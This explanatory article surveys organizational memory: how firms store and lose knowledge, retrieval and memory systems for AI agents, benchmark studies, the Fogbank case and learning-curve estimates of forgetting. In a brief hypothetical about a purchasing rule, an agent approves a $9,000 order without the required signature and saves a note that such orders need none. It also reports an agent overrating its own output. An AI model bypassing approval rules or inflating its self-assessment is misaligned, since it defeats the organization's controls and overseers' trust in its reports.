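# Lessons from organizational memory failures for AI agents working inside institutions

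## What organizational memory is and how AI agents use it

Organizational memory is what an organization retains from its past and can use in present decisions. Some of it is in people's heads, and the rest is in routines, documents and computer systems. Management researchers have used the term since 1991. Organizational memory became a practical matter for software when companies began giving AI agents access to their wikis, tickets and shared folders. An agent here is a language model that carries out tasks in several steps, using tools such as search, file editing and messaging.

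Suppose a company issues a memo in March requiring a director's signature on any order above $5,000. A second memo in June raises the limit to $10,000, and a third in September withdraws the June change. All three memos are still in the shared folder in October, when an employee asks an agent for the current limit. The answer is $5,000, but only the oldest memo contains that figure, and the newest may contain no figure at all.

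*Mem++* (Yehia, Abdelkareem et al., 2026), a paper on a memory system for agents, uses a simpler version of this case to show how a company's record differs from a chat log. In a chat, one person's later statement usually updates an earlier one, but in a company many people write independently, and a changed decision arrives as a new document. When a later decision or rule replaces an earlier one, which is called supersession, the earlier document often stays in the store.

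### Where an organization keeps what it knows

The standard account of organizational memory comes from James Walsh and Gerardo Ungson's article *Organizational Memory*, published in the Academy of Management Review in 1991. More than 300 articles had cited it by 2010 (Anderson and Sun, 2010, *What have scholars retrieved from Walsh and Ungson (1991)?*). It defines organizational memory as "stored information from an organization's history" that people can use in present decisions (quoted in Fiedler and Welpe, 2010, *How do organizations remember?*). The account covers how an organization acquires, retains and retrieves information.

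Organizational memory retains more than facts. Florescu and Ispas (2022), in *A Literature Review on Organizational Memory from 1991 to 2021*, stress that for Walsh and Ungson memory grows out of interpretations of decisions and their consequences. Knowing that the last price rise drove away the largest customer is memory, whereas a price list is information. That memory helps only if someone recalls it when the next price rise is being considered.

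Walsh and Ungson named five places inside an organization where its memory is stored, and one outside it. An agent with ordinary access to company files can draw on some of these places much more than others.

| Place | What it holds | What an agent can read |
|---|---|---|
| Individuals | Recollections, beliefs, ways of thinking | Only what people write down or tell the agent |
| Culture | Shared language, stories, symbols, beliefs | Traces in messages and documents |
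| Routines ("transformations") | Processes, procedures, rules | Written procedures and system logs, but few of the shortcuts staff take |
| Structures | Roles in the organization | Organization charts and permission lists, which may not match who really decides |
| Physical workplace ("ecology") | The layout and setting of the work | Almost nothing |
| Outside archives | What former employees, partners, consultants and competitors know | Published material, rarely the rest |

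Walsh and Ungson's list of the places where organizational memory is stored omits databases and paper files, which an agent reads best. Ackerman and Halverson, in *Considering an Organization's Memory*, assume this was an oversight. A more recent review, *Recent findings on organizational unlearning and intentional forgetting research (2019–2022)*, includes digital storage.

Ackerman and Halverson also showed that a database alone does little of the work of organizational memory. They spent 18 months observing a telephone hotline that answered employees' questions about benefits and personnel policy. At the start of one call, a worker they call Joan used three software systems, the telephone system and a piece of scratch paper, which she used to carry a number from one terminal to another. Her colleagues relied on sticky notes, manuals and, above all, each other. Much of Joan's skill lay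 in knowing which of these many sources to consult. An AI agent doing her job could query the databases faster, but it could not read the sticky notes or overhear colleagues in the next cubicle.

Florescu and Ispas add that information counts as part of an organization's memory only if someone can access it when they need it. By that test, an agent and a human colleague at the same firm have different organizational memories.

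### Knowledge that nobody wrote down

Tacit knowledge is knowledge that people use in their work but have not written down, and sometimes cannot. The idea goes back to the philosopher Michael Polanyi. *Knowledge Activation* (2026), a paper on AI agents in software development, applies it to programmers, arguing that much of what makes a developer effective inside a large company lies in practice and judgment that no document contains, so senior engineers have to supply the missing background to agents by hand.

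Some kinds of tacit knowledge are easier to recover than others. *Hivemind* (2026), a proposal for letting employees' agents share what they have learned, uses three categories from the sociologist Harry Collins. Relational tacit knowledge arises in individual practice and in exchanges between people, such as the reason a team chose one supplier over another. Somatic knowledge is bodily skill. Collective knowledge belongs to the group as a whole. The proposal covers only relational knowledge, and even then the system is expected to capture only residues, the traces that surface when someone works with an AI system.

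An organization's records also imply facts that no document states. *Era by Eon* (Gruenbaum, Porat and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on such facts in a simulated financial-technology company with 3,000 support tickets and 3,506 recorded sales calls. One question asks what service credit the company owes a certain customer. The contract record shows zero, but on a recorded call a salesperson promised five percentage points for every month of the contract in which the customer had to open an urgent ticket, up to fifteen. The tickets show four such months, so the cap applies and the right answer is 15 percent.

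The best of twelve agents got 18 of its 24 attempts right on questions like this, and four of the six models got at most 6 right. Lack of ability does not fully explain these failures, because the four strongest models answered 22 to 25 of 27 questions correctly when the question or a document stated every rule and the agents could run code. The hardest hidden-knowledge questions asked for one record among several lookalikes, such as which of three renewal offers a customer had signed. On two such questions, the agents gave only one correct answer in 84 combined attempts. The three purchasing memos pose a similar problem.

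### Accidental and deliberate forgetting

Martin de Holan and Phillips (2004) observed in *Remembrance of Things Past?* that management researchers had studied at length how organizations create, transfer and retain knowledge, but had paid much less attention to how they forget it. With Thomas Lawrence, they classified forgetting in *Managing Organizational Forgetting*, published in MIT Sloan Management Review, by whether it is accidental or intentional and whether the knowledge is new or entrenched. Accidentally losing entrenched knowledge is memory decay, while losing new knowledge because nobody secures it is a failure to capture. A company can also intentionally unlearn an entrenched practice, or avoid bad habits by dropping new ones before they take hold.

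Accidental loss is expensive because the company has to reinvent or buy back what it once had. Deliberate forgetting can be worth the effort, since old knowledge can keep a company from changing, and some knowledge, such as a bad habit learned from a partner, was never worth keeping. *Intentional Forgetting in Organizations* draws on human memory to argue that a new routine takes hold more easily once the organization removes cues that remind people of the old one, such as an old form left on the counter.

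Staff who have worked under the September purchasing limit for a while stop thinking about the June limit, so the June memo in the folder does them little harm. But an agent that uses a search index can still retrieve that memo, which matches a question about purchasing limits as well in October as it did in July. Somebody therefore has to mark the memo as outdated or remove it, and if it is removed, an auditor may later be unable to check which limit applied in August. Agents' own memory systems do not yet solve this problem. In the survey *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents*, Du (2026) compares four recent benchmarks and finds that only one explicitly tests selective forgetting, and that most systems fail it conspicuously.

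### How institutional knowledge reaches an agent

When an agent acts, it can use only information from its model's weights or its context. The weights are the numbers that training adjusts, and the context is all the text the model receives as input when it produces an answer or action.

The knowledge in a model's weights comes mostly from general text. *From Process Models to Composable Agentic Workflows* (2026) notes that the weights are unlikely to contain information specific to one enterprise, and *Organizational Memory for Agentic Business Process Execution* (2026) likewise holds that agents need a separate source for a company's own procedures. For example, according to *Shared Organizational Memory for Enterprise Coding Agents* (2026), a model has no reliable prior knowledge of a company's internal programming languages and must learn from the code and tools around it. A company can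 train a model further on its own documents, but Du points out that knowledge in weights is hard to audit, hard to delete and expensive to update. If the company had trained the $10,000 limit into a model in June, it would have had no simple way to remove it in September. Training also loses provenance, the record of a statement's source, author, date and authority.

An instruction file, such as AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, is one that a coding agent reads at the start of every session, so the agent doesn't have to search for what it contains. It might list the commands that build the software and the folders to leave alone. Knowledge is still lost when people leave out what seems obvious to them or don't update the file when the practice changes. Models also recall information from the middle of a long context less reliably than from its beginning or end, so every rule added to a long file makes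 the others a little easier to miss.

Most of what a company has written won't fit in one file. Agents can instead use retrieval, which means searching a store of documents and placing the best matches in the model's context. Each step can lose information.

Software first splits documents into passages. This can put a purchasing limit in one passage and its exceptions in the next. Yehia and colleagues add that splitting separates a passage from any later version of it. Very small passages break up an argument, while very large ones make the useful sentence hard to find.

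The software then indexes the passages. It usually turns each one into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings, and it may also keep an ordinary word index. Embeddings can fail to distinguish exact identifiers, such as contract numbers, which the word index can match. Neither index records which decision replaced which unless someone adds that information.

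When a question comes in, the system ranks the passages against it. Mem++ merges the rankings from several indexes with a standard formula:

score(d) = Σ wᵢ / (γ + rankᵢ(d))

Here rankᵢ(d) is the position of document d in the list from index i, wᵢ is the weight of that index, and γ is a constant that reduces the advantage of the top positions. The formula does not account for whether a rule is still in force. A question about the purchasing limit may well resemble the March and June memos, which state limits, more than a September memo that says only that the June change no longer applies. The question can also be a poor search query. In Du's example, a user asks "Why did that crash?" and needs a log from two sessions earlier, which may share almost no words with the question.

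Finally, the system inserts the top results into the context. Results below the cut-off never reach the model, and if the software leaves out the dates, the model may be unable to put the memos in chronological order.

Mem++ is designed to avoid several of these losses. It keeps every document whole, with its date, retrieves only documents written up to the time the question asks about, and reserves three places in the results for the most recent matches. Yehia and colleagues tested it on OrgMemBench, which has 73 questions about 443 documents from one fictional organization. With GPT-4.1 mini as the answering model, Mem++ scored 57.6 out of 100, against 55.0 for ordinary retrieval and 44.5 for the best competing memory system, which rewrites what it reads into structured notes. Its lead over ordinary retrieval is small given only 73 questions, and ordinary retrieval did far better on contradictions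 between documents (75.4 against 47.2). The larger gap between systems that keep the original text and systems that rewrite it is more believable. Every method scored below 23 on questions about the chain of reasons behind a decision.

Putting the whole record into the context scored only 17.8. Yehia and colleagues take this as a sign that having every document is not enough to tell which version holds. They also mention that in a different run on this benchmark, the answering model read only the first 40,000 characters. If the same limit applied here, the model never saw most of the record, and the low score would be much weaker evidence for their interpretation.

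Agent memory consists of notes, facts or lessons saved from earlier work and supplied to an agent in later tasks. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Memory in the Age of AI Agents*, divide its life into formation, when the system selects something worth saving; evolution, when it merges entries, resolves conflicts or discards them; and retrieval. Ordinary retrieval gives access to a fixed body of documents, whereas this store changes as the agent works. Du writes the loop as two equations, here slightly simplified:

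actionₜ = π(inputₜ, R(Mₜ, inputₜ), goalsₜ)

Mₜ₊₁ = U(Mₜ, inputₜ, actionₜ, feedbackₜ)

M is the memory, R reads from it, U updates it, and π is the model that chooses the agent's actions. The second equation includes the agent's action, so each action affects what the agent later remembers, and one bad entry can affect many later steps.

Saving loses information as well. A system that reduces the June memo to "purchasing limit: $10,000" drops the reason, the conditions and the approver's name, and no later query can recover them. Some systems overwrite an old fact when a conflicting one arrives, so a proposal can erase an approved decision. Repeated summarizing tends to drop rare details, which may include the most important instruction. An agent can also save a false conclusion, such as that a certain tool always fails, and then never use the tool again, so it never discovers the mistake.

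### Six ways the purchasing rule can go wrong

The purchasing rule could fail in any of six ways, all of which can happen without an AI agent. Unwritten knowledge can be lost, as when the finance director explained the September reversal in a meeting, took no notes and later left. Documents that were correct when written can become outdated when circumstances change, as the June memo did. Content can also be distorted, for example when a summary of the rule includes the figure but omits the exception for emergency repairs.

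Knowledge can also be misrouted. The September memo is accurate and clear, but it goes to the finance department and never reaches the people and agents who place the orders. Wrong lessons can stay in use, as when an agent approves a $9,000 order without a signature, nobody objects, and the agent saves a note that orders of this size don't need one. The organization can also lose its checkers, the people who know the work well enough to notice that the order should have had a signature.

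## Unwritten knowledge: the loss of Fogbank, and agents that lack a firm's unwritten rules

Fogbank is the code name of a secret material in the W76, a nuclear warhead that US Navy submarines carry. The government made Fogbank in the 1980s and then stopped. In 2000 it began a program to extend the warhead's life and needed more Fogbank, but no longer knew how to make it. The resulting problems cost $69 million and delayed the first refurbished warhead by a year.

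The fullest public account is *Nuclear Weapons* (2009), by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress. It reports that the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which maintains the warheads, had kept few records of how Fogbank was made, and that almost everyone with experience of making it had retired or left. The production buildings were gone too, except for a pilot plant that could make small test quantities. Economists have measured how skill fades in shipyards when production pauses, but this pause was long enough for most of the workforce to leave.

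NNSA saw the risk early. In 2000 it ranked Fogbank among the program's most serious technical problems and planned to build a new factory at its Y-12 plant in Tennessee, soon enough to leave two years for trial runs. Meanwhile, staff would practice in the pilot plant, and researchers would look into a substitute material that was easier to make.

Little of this happened on time. The factory, Y-12's first new one in 30 years, opened about a year late. NNSA stopped the pilot work in 2003 to pay for other warheads, and did less of it than planned after restarting in 2004. It had already shelved the substitute. The Navy preferred Fogbank, which had a proven record in nuclear tests, and computer models could not yet show that a substitute would behave the same way. NNSA was also confident that it could make Fogbank because it had done so before. Its own review of another warhead program lists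 "we did it before so we can do it again" as an assumption that is often wrong.

In March 2007 NNSA discovered problems in the final batches. It declared a "Code Blue", which gave Fogbank priority at its laboratories and factories, but still missed its September deadline. It finished the first refurbished warhead in September 2008.

### The impurity

Los Alamos National Laboratory, which designed the warhead's nuclear components, published its own account, "Fogbank: Lost Knowledge Regained", in 2009. The War Zone's *Fogbank Is Mysterious Material Used In Nukes* quotes it: "Most personnel involved with the original production process were no longer available". The new team therefore reconstructed the process from historical records.

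According to Historic Mysteries, a popular history site, the team found that Fogbank made with the reconstructed process lacked an important impurity present in the original. The new plant cleaned its ingredients with methods developed after Fogbank was invented, which removed the substance that produced the impurity. Once the engineers understood this, they could control the product's quality better than the original makers had.

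A history site is weak evidence for a claim about the chemistry of a classified material. But *Curating the Stockpile*, a short post by the disarmament group Nuclear Watch New Mexico, draws the same lesson ("It's the impurity, stupid!") from the Los Alamos article.

The original makers did not know they depended on the impurity, so neither interviews with every retiring worker nor a complete set of instructions would have revealed it. Chemical analyses of the old ingredients or a few sealed samples of them might have helped, and people can keep those without understanding why they matter.

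### Lost knowledge or bad management?

The press mostly described the Fogbank episode as a case of forgetting. According to the Washington Examiner's *The Fog of War*, NNSA itself called it "lost knowledge".

GAO put more weight on management. It concluded that NNSA might have avoided the delay and extra cost by carrying out its own plan, and noted that the factory's late opening matched the warhead's delay almost exactly. The warhead's manager had no authority over the factory's construction. When NNSA and the builder disagreed about which safety rules applied, the manager could only refer the dispute to superiors, who did not resolve it.

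Only part of the $69 million went to relearning how to make Fogbank. NNSA spent $22 million fixing Fogbank production and $23 million on the substitute, which it took up again in 2007. The remaining $24 million kept the assembly plant in Texas on standby and maintained the skills of its technicians, who had no warheads to assemble.

NNSA gave a milder description in answers that the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation published. It said such difficulties were to be expected with any new production line for a complex material, and that retirements had "further complicated" the work. The agency had an obvious reason to describe its troubles as normal. Advocates of new warheads had a reason to make them sound worse because, as Nuclear Watch New Mexico recalls, the loss of Fogbank was used to argue that the country could not keep refurbishing its old warheads forever and should design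 new ones.

The two explanations are largely compatible. NNSA needed two years of trial runs because it had lost the process, and poor management then cut them to one. Keeping the old staff would have helped, but probably not with the impurity, because the modern cleaning would still have removed it. They might have recognized a bad batch sooner.

### Can weapons knowledge die out?

The sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi had made a much larger claim in 1995, arguing that designing nuclear weapons depends on tacit knowledge, so the ability could disappear along with the people who practice it. In a summary for The Independent, they wrote that a disarmed world could reinvent the bomb, but only through a learning process much like the original invention.

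Their evidence includes how badly the first bomb designers misjudged the job. Physicists in the Manhattan Project expected the hard part to be producing enough plutonium or enriched uranium. Eugene Wigner, a future Nobel laureate, advised Edward Teller not to join Los Alamos because he thought designing the bomb would be too easy. The laboratory eventually needed several thousand staff.

Fogbank supports the first half of this argument, because a well-funded agency with scientists and a strong motive could not relearn how to make the material just by reading its records. It is weaker evidence for how long such a loss would last. NNSA solved the problem within about a year and a half of discovering the bad batches, but it had a working pilot plant and, in its old warheads, the original material. A country that had disarmed decades earlier might have neither.

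People at Los Alamos still worry about losing unwritten knowledge. In its magazine, Los Alamos National Laboratory (2026) reports that a new weapons physicist takes five to ten years to become truly productive. Ron Cosimi, a retired director of nuclear tests, says knowledge used to go "from one brain to another, and now a lot of it is gone." Over eight years, the laboratory has recorded more than 100 videos of staff, many close to retirement, explaining their work.

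It has also launched Terrier, a chatbot that searches more than two million documents, most of whose authors have left. Before using language models, the team estimated that a person would need about 2,000 years to catalogue and index the collection. The laboratory still uses records from Rocky Flats, a closed plant in Colorado whose staff documented in detail how they made thousands of plutonium cores. A tool like Terrier could have helped the Fogbank team find the surviving records faster, but it could not have found the impurity in those records.

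### Three kinds of missing knowledge

"Unwritten" covers at least three different situations, and a company that gives an agent its documents can run into all of them.

People can explain some of the knowledge they never write down. For example, the finance director who reversed the purchasing limit in September could have said why in two sentences if anyone had asked before the director left.

Other knowledge is visible only in practice. When NNSA restarted the pilot plant, it learned that certain techniques strongly affected the product's quality. Similarly, an experienced buyer may spot a suspicious invoice at a glance but struggle to explain how.

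Sometimes a process depends on something nobody knows about, as Fogbank production depended on an impurity. Suppose a clerk retypes every order by hand and occasionally notices a duplicate. Nobody, including the clerk, thinks of this as a check. If the company then gives the job to an agent that copies orders perfectly, duplicates start getting through, and there is no record of why.

### An agent that did not notice what it lacked

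Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *PRAXIS*, tested whether better access to a project's files makes up for missing tacit knowledge. OpenHands, an open-source coding agent running DeepSeek-V3.2, solved 19.1 percent of the tasks in KoCo-Bench, a set of programming tasks from 25 real software projects.

They then gave it the source code of everything the correct solution relies on, which is what a perfect search would have returned. The score rose only to about 23 percent. Letting the agent explore the project and write summaries of this code raised it only slightly more.

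In one of the failures, for example, the agent had to write a function that sets up a search engine for documents. Its version followed the patterns in the surrounding code and ran without errors, but it failed every test because it broke two unwritten rules.

The first rule concerns the embeddings used for search. Elsewhere in this project, the software puts each user's question into a fixed template before turning it into an embedding. The documents need the same template, or their embeddings can't be compared properly with those of the questions. The agent embedded the documents without the template. The embedding service returned no error, but the search got worse.

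The second rule required the new function to register its language model in a shared directory, where other parts of the program look it up. The agent instead passed the model directly to the search engine. That worked for the search engine, but the other parts found no model in the directory and silently switched to a default one.

The Fogbank engineers similarly followed the records they had and made a finished product, and the fault appeared only when somebody checked it. The programming task came with tests, but in a company without them, employees would have received slightly worse search results for months, with no error message to suggest a cause.

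Jiang and colleagues also read the agent's reasoning and found that the agent never looked for either rule and showed no sign of suspecting a gap. An instruction to ask a colleague when in doubt would not have helped, because the agent was not in doubt. Based on this case and the other failures they studied, the researchers describe this as a general property of tacit knowledge, but they do not count how often it happened, and some agents may well notice some gaps.

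### Learning the rules by rebuilding old code

Their remedy, also called PRAXIS, makes the agent practice on code that already works. The system picks an important function in the project, deletes its contents, and asks the agent to write it again from a description. It then runs the old and new versions on the same inputs and collects every case where they disagree:

D = {(x, f̂(x), f\*(x)) : f̂(x) ≠ f\*(x)}

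Here x is an input, f\*(x) is what the original function returns, and f̂(x) is what the agent's version returns. The agent sees the disagreements and gets up to three rounds to correct its code. If it still fails, the system shows it the original function.

The agent then writes short notes about what it had been missing. Each note contains the rule, when it applies, the evidence for it, and a confidence score between 0 and 1. The system attaches the note to the relevant code and to connected code where it also matters. When an agent later opens that code, the note appears automatically, which is important because an agent that doesn't know about a rule won't search for it.

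With these notes the agent solved 32.1 percent of the 131 tasks, six more tasks than the best competing system, which solved 27.5 percent. The benefit depended heavily on the model. GPT-5.5 rose from 16 to 43 percent, while Qwen3.6-Plus gained less than two points. On a separate set of bug-fixing tasks from scientific software, the score rose from 27.2 to 31.2 percent.

When the system took its notes straight from the source code, its score fell to 27.5 percent, and Jiang and colleagues conclude that practice is essential. But that is still 8.4 points above the plain agent, or nearly two-thirds of the full gain. So a good deal of this knowledge was available in the code to a system that read it carefully and delivered the result at the right moment. For example, the template rule isn't stated in any comment, but anyone could work it out by comparing how the project handles questions with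 how it handles documents.

The notes can also be wrong. Two engineers who checked 75 of them gave an average of 4.28 out of 5 for truthfulness, which is good but leaves room for errors. When several notes express the same rule, the system merges them and raises the confidence:

merged confidence = 1 − (1 − c₁)(1 − c₂) … (1 − cₙ)

Two notes at 0.7 become one at 0.91. Both notes come from the same model reading related code, so they may well repeat the same mistake. The increase would be reasonable if they came from two independent witnesses.

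The bigger limitation is that PRAXIS needs a correct answer to compare with. Software projects have plenty of working code that can provide one, but a company that wants an agent to handle complaints or negotiate with suppliers usually has no function that returns the right outcome.

### Asking employees

When employees can put unwritten knowledge into words, the obvious way to get it is to ask them. In *Leveraging Large Language Models for Tacit Knowledge Discovery in Organizational Contexts*, Zuin, Mastelini and colleagues (2025) built an agent that asks one employee after another what a database table means. After each answer, the agent updates its description of the table, scores and criticizes the result, and decides whether to continue or talk to somebody else. If an employee names a colleague who might know more, the agent puts that colleague at the top of its list.

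They tested the agent in 864 simulated conversations at invented companies of 20, 75 or 200 people. GPT-4o mini played the employees. In each company one person started out knowing everything about the table, and facts spread from that person to others in the way an infection does. The rate at which people passed a fact on fell over time:

β(t) = β₀e^(−γt)

β₀ is the starting rate and γ sets how quickly it falls. The result is a company in which most people know a few pieces and some know nothing.

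The headline result is 94.9 percent "full-knowledge recall". A run counted as a success if the final description mentioned every column of the table, and the agent knew the table's name and columns before its first conversation. The figure therefore mostly shows that the agent rarely dropped a column, not that it recovered nearly everything.

The other measures are more informative. A language model rated the agent's column descriptions against the originals, giving them 4.37 out of 5 for faithfulness but only 2.65 for coherence. The agent also somewhat overrated its own work, scoring its final descriptions 7.4 out of 10 on average before it could see the original and 6.7 after.

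The most encouraging finding is that the agent could assemble a decent account from people who each knew a part, which would be useful after an expert has left. In the 200-person companies, it spoke to the one full expert in only 14 percent of runs, yet across the simulations its descriptions were nearly as faithful when it hadn't spoken to the expert as when it had.

But knowledge is easier to collect in the simulation than in a real firm, because every fact an employee "knew" was already written as a sentence in that employee's prompt. Real employees misremember, get busy, and leave out whatever seems too obvious to mention. They may also suspect that the agent collecting their knowledge is there to replace them. Zuin and colleagues have begun a trial with real employees at Kunumi, the company where they work, and mention better documentation as a preliminary result, but give no figures.

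### Watching experts instead of asking them

Cho, Funk and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves*, tried to uncover knowledge that is visible only in practice by studying how good math tutors respond to children's mistakes. In one exchange, a tutor asked how many cookies Mike has left if he had 4 and ate 3, and the child answered 10. A novice tutor called the answer a good try and awarded a point. An expert suggested drawing four cookies and erasing the three that Mike ate.

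In earlier research, four expert tutors explained their thinking in interviews, which the researchers turned into a three-step guide. Cho and colleagues instead gave GPT-4o 320 exchanges, each pairing a novice's reply with an expert's reply to the same mistake, and asked it to work out how the experts think. It produced an eight-step guide.

They then recruited people with no experience of tutoring math. The final sample was 456 people in five groups, which received different guides or none. Each person replied to five mistakes, and GPT-4o scored the replies from 0 to 10 for usefulness and for how caring they sounded. The table shows three of the groups.

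| Guide the novices received | People | Average gap to the experts' replies |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99 | 0.84 points |
| Written from interviews with experts | 87 | 0.43 points |
| Written by GPT-4o from the experts' replies | 91 | −0.09 points |

A negative gap means the novices scored slightly higher than the experts. The difference between the two guides, about half a point, is statistically significant.

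The paper's title claims more than the results support. About four-fifths of the advantage came from sounding caring, and the two guides did not differ significantly in usefulness. They also differ in format. The guide from the interviews is a menu of eleven strategies for the tutor to choose from, including "Encourage the student". The first instruction in GPT-4o's guide is to acknowledge the student's effort. A beginner can follow that immediately, and GPT-4o then rewards it. The experiment may therefore be as much evidence that instructions work better than menus as that a model understood the experts better than they understood themselves.

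The benefit depended on both the examples and the model. When GPT-4o wrote a guide without seeing any exchanges, novices did no better with it than with the experts' own. In a related test where models wrote the replies themselves, guides from Claude 3 Haiku, an older and weaker model, brought no improvement.

### Comparison needs something to compare with

PRAXIS compares the agent's code with code that works. The tutoring study gave the model an expert's reply next to a novice's. The Fogbank team found the impurity by comparing the new material with the old. In each case someone had kept an example of good work, and comparing against it revealed a rule that might not have emerged from asking questions alone.

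Comparing new results with old ones can even uncover knowledge that nobody was aware of, because people can notice a difference without understanding the old result. A company handing a task to an agent could have staff and the agent both do the work for a few months, and have someone investigate every case where they disagree. This would quickly reveal the checks made by the clerk who caught duplicate orders, because the agent would let through a handful of orders that the clerk had stopped.

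The comparison would still miss what staff know about rare events. If no supplier goes bankrupt during those months, it will not reveal what the old purchasing staff knew to do when one did. The organization also has to make the comparison while the old way of working still exists. Canada cut its experienced pay staff before it had shown that its new payroll system, Phoenix, worked. An organization that does the same with an agent loses the people whose work it would need for the comparison.

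## How fast firms forget: shipyards, pizza shops and an aircraft line

Most interruptions in production are shorter than Fogbank's, and part of the workforce stays. Economists have used these interruptions to estimate how quickly a firm loses what it has learned from practice. Estimates of how much remains after a year range from about 3 percent to possibly all of it.

The estimates build on the learning curve. In 1936 T. P. Wright showed that the labor needed to build an aircraft falls as a factory builds more of them. Benkard, in *Learning and Forgetting* (2000), gives the usual formula, here with slightly different symbols:

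hours = A × K^θ

K is the factory's experience, measured as the number of aircraft it has built. A is the labor the first aircraft takes, and θ is a negative number that sets how fast the hours fall. Based on Wright's figures, engineers expected the labor per aircraft to fall 20 percent with every doubling of K, which corresponds to a θ of about −0.32. If the first aircraft takes 100,000 hours, the second takes 80,000, the fourth 64,000 and the eighth about 51,000.

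In this formula, an aircraft built twenty years ago counts for as much as one built last month. Linda Argote, Sara Beckman and Dennis Epple changed that in *The Persistence and Transfer of Learning in Industrial Settings* (1990) by letting experience wear away:

K(t) = λK(t−1) + q(t)

K(t) is now the stock of experience in month t, q(t) is the number of units the firm makes that month, and λ is the share of the previous month's stock that the firm keeps. If λ is 1, the firm loses nothing and the model reduces to the ordinary learning curve. If λ is below 1 and output is constant, K levels off at q/(1−λ), which is 25 months of output when λ is 0.96 and four months when λ is 0.75.

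Nobody can observe K directly, so researchers choose a trial value of λ, calculate K from the production record, and see how well it predicts the firm's reported hours or costs. They then search for the values of λ and θ that fit best. This works only if output has gone up and down. Benkard points out that with steady output, the same data could fit a 20 percent learning rate with no forgetting, or a 25 percent learning rate with 5 percent forgetting.

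### Liberty ships

During the Second World War, 16 American shipyards built 2,699 Liberty ships, a standard cargo vessel, in four years (Thompson 1999, *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Learn?*). Because many yards were making what looked like the same product, researchers have often used the program to study learning.

Argote, Beckman and Epple estimated that the yards lost 15 to 25 percent of their knowledge every month, so λ was between 0.75 and 0.85. A yard that stopped work for a year would have 3 percent of its experience left at 0.75 (0.75¹²) and 14 percent at 0.85. The researchers also tested whether hiring and firing explained the loss and found no significant effect, which is surprising if the knowledge was mostly in the workers' heads.

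Thompson (2007), in *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Forget?*, repeated the exercise with records from the National Archives and found rates of forgetting that were much smaller and "may well be zero". With the new data, Thompson could account for changes in what each yard was building. If a yard switches to a less familiar design, its hours go up, and the increase can look like forgetting in a model that treats all ships as identical.

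A blog post, *The Organisational Forgetting Curve*, quotes the researcher César Hidalgo, who gives a more precise figure for Thompson's result. He puts the loss at 3 to 6 percent a month and concludes that an idle yard would lose half its knowledge in about a year. That is true only at the upper end of the range. At 3 percent a month, the yard would still have 69 percent of its knowledge after a year.

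It is uncertain how much these yards learned from experience. In a 1997 draft of the earlier paper, Thompson found that as output per worker rose at Calship, one of the largest yards, equipment per worker also rose and quality fell. He measured quality by the chance that a ship would develop fractures serious enough to endanger the crew. Some of the gains credited to experience therefore probably came from new machinery and lower quality. An estimate of λ from such data partly reflects those changes, which have little to do with memory.

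### Pizza shops

Darr, Argote and Epple (1995), in *The Acquisition, Transfer, and Depreciation of Knowledge in Service Organizations*, followed 36 pizza stores in southwestern Pennsylvania for a year and a half. The stores belonged to one chain but had ten owners. The cost of each pizza fell as a store gained experience, but stores quickly lost the knowledge that had lowered it.

How quickly firms forget is less clear than later accounts suggest. Benkard treats the estimates for both shipyards and pizza shops as monthly, with 75 to 85 percent of experience kept each month, and concludes that 5 to 15 percent survives a year. But the pizza data were weekly. If the stores kept 85 percent each week, they would have about half left after four weeks and almost nothing after a year.

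Darr, Argote and Epple also found that knowledge passed between stores with the same owner but not between stores with different owners, even though all 36 stores made the same chain's pizzas.

### An aircraft line that got slower

Lockheed built 250 L-1011 passenger jets between 1970 and 1984, at a rate of 4 to 42 a year. Benkard obtained the labor hours for 238 of them. Plane number 112, in the fifth year, took 226,000 hours, about a sixth as many as the first. After that the hours rose, which can't happen on an ordinary learning curve.

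Benkard argues that Lockheed lost experience when production slowed and had to retrain people when it picked up. The union contract made this worse. Senior workers could claim better jobs that opened up, and others then moved into the jobs they had left, so one vacancy could put as many as ten people into unfamiliar work. Even those who stayed in the same job got little practice, because a single assembly could take four weeks.

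The basic estimate of λ is 0.952 a month, which leaves 55 percent of experience after a year. But in 1978 Lockheed also started making a shorter version of the plane, and only about 70 percent of the existing experience was useful for it. Once Benkard allowed for that, his estimate of λ rose to 0.960, which leaves 61 percent.

The effect of lost experience on labor hours also depends on θ, which Benkard estimates at −0.63. At that value, losing 39 percent of experience in a year without production means the next plane would need about 36 percent more labor. With the same θ and a λ of 0.75, it would need almost nine times as much labor as before the break.

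Adding λ to the plain learning curve reduces the unexplained variation in hours from roughly two-fifths to less than a tenth. But a good fit doesn't rule out other causes that happened at the same time.

Kleiner, Nickelsburg and Pilarski (2012), in *Organizational and Individual Learning and Forgetting*, argue that simpler explanations do at least as well. Nickelsburg and Pilarski had been economists at McDonnell Douglas, where they analyzed the costs of another jet, the company's MD-80. Clement (2011) reports in a Minneapolis Fed article, *Is forgetting a problem?*, that their model includes strikes, parts shortages, and the number of aircraft grounded for maintenance. Grounded planes matter because airlines may demand spare parts that the factory then has to take from unfinished aircraft.

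These factors closely tracked the MD-80's costs, including a rise in costs when output increased. When Kleiner and colleagues applied the model to the L-1011, forgetting mattered much less than Benkard had found. But they had no Lockheed data on parts shortages and used a substitute measure, so their case is stronger for the MD-80.

They also point out that costs rose only slightly around strikes and soon returned to normal. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the 1977 strike at Lockheed lasted only about three months. By Benkard's estimates, even a complete stop of that length would add only about 8 percent to the hours for the next plane. Benkard tested whether the strike explained the later increase and found that it did not, but never tested parts shortages directly. Moderate forgetting combined with a supply problem seems the most likely explanation.

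### Why the estimates differ so much

| Estimate | Kept each month | Left after a year |
|---|---|---|
| Shipyards, Argote, Beckman and Epple | 75–85% | 3–14% |
| Shipyards, Thompson's result as quoted in *The Organisational Forgetting Curve* | 94–97% | 48–69% |
| L-1011, Benkard, ignoring the new version | 95.2% | 55% |
| L-1011, Benkard, allowing for the new version | 96.0% | 61% |

Better data mostly lowered the estimated losses. λ is calculated from the rise in costs that the rest of the model doesn't explain, so a missing part or an unfamiliar design looks like forgetting unless the model accounts for it. The high early estimates are therefore poor guides to how fast a firm forgets.

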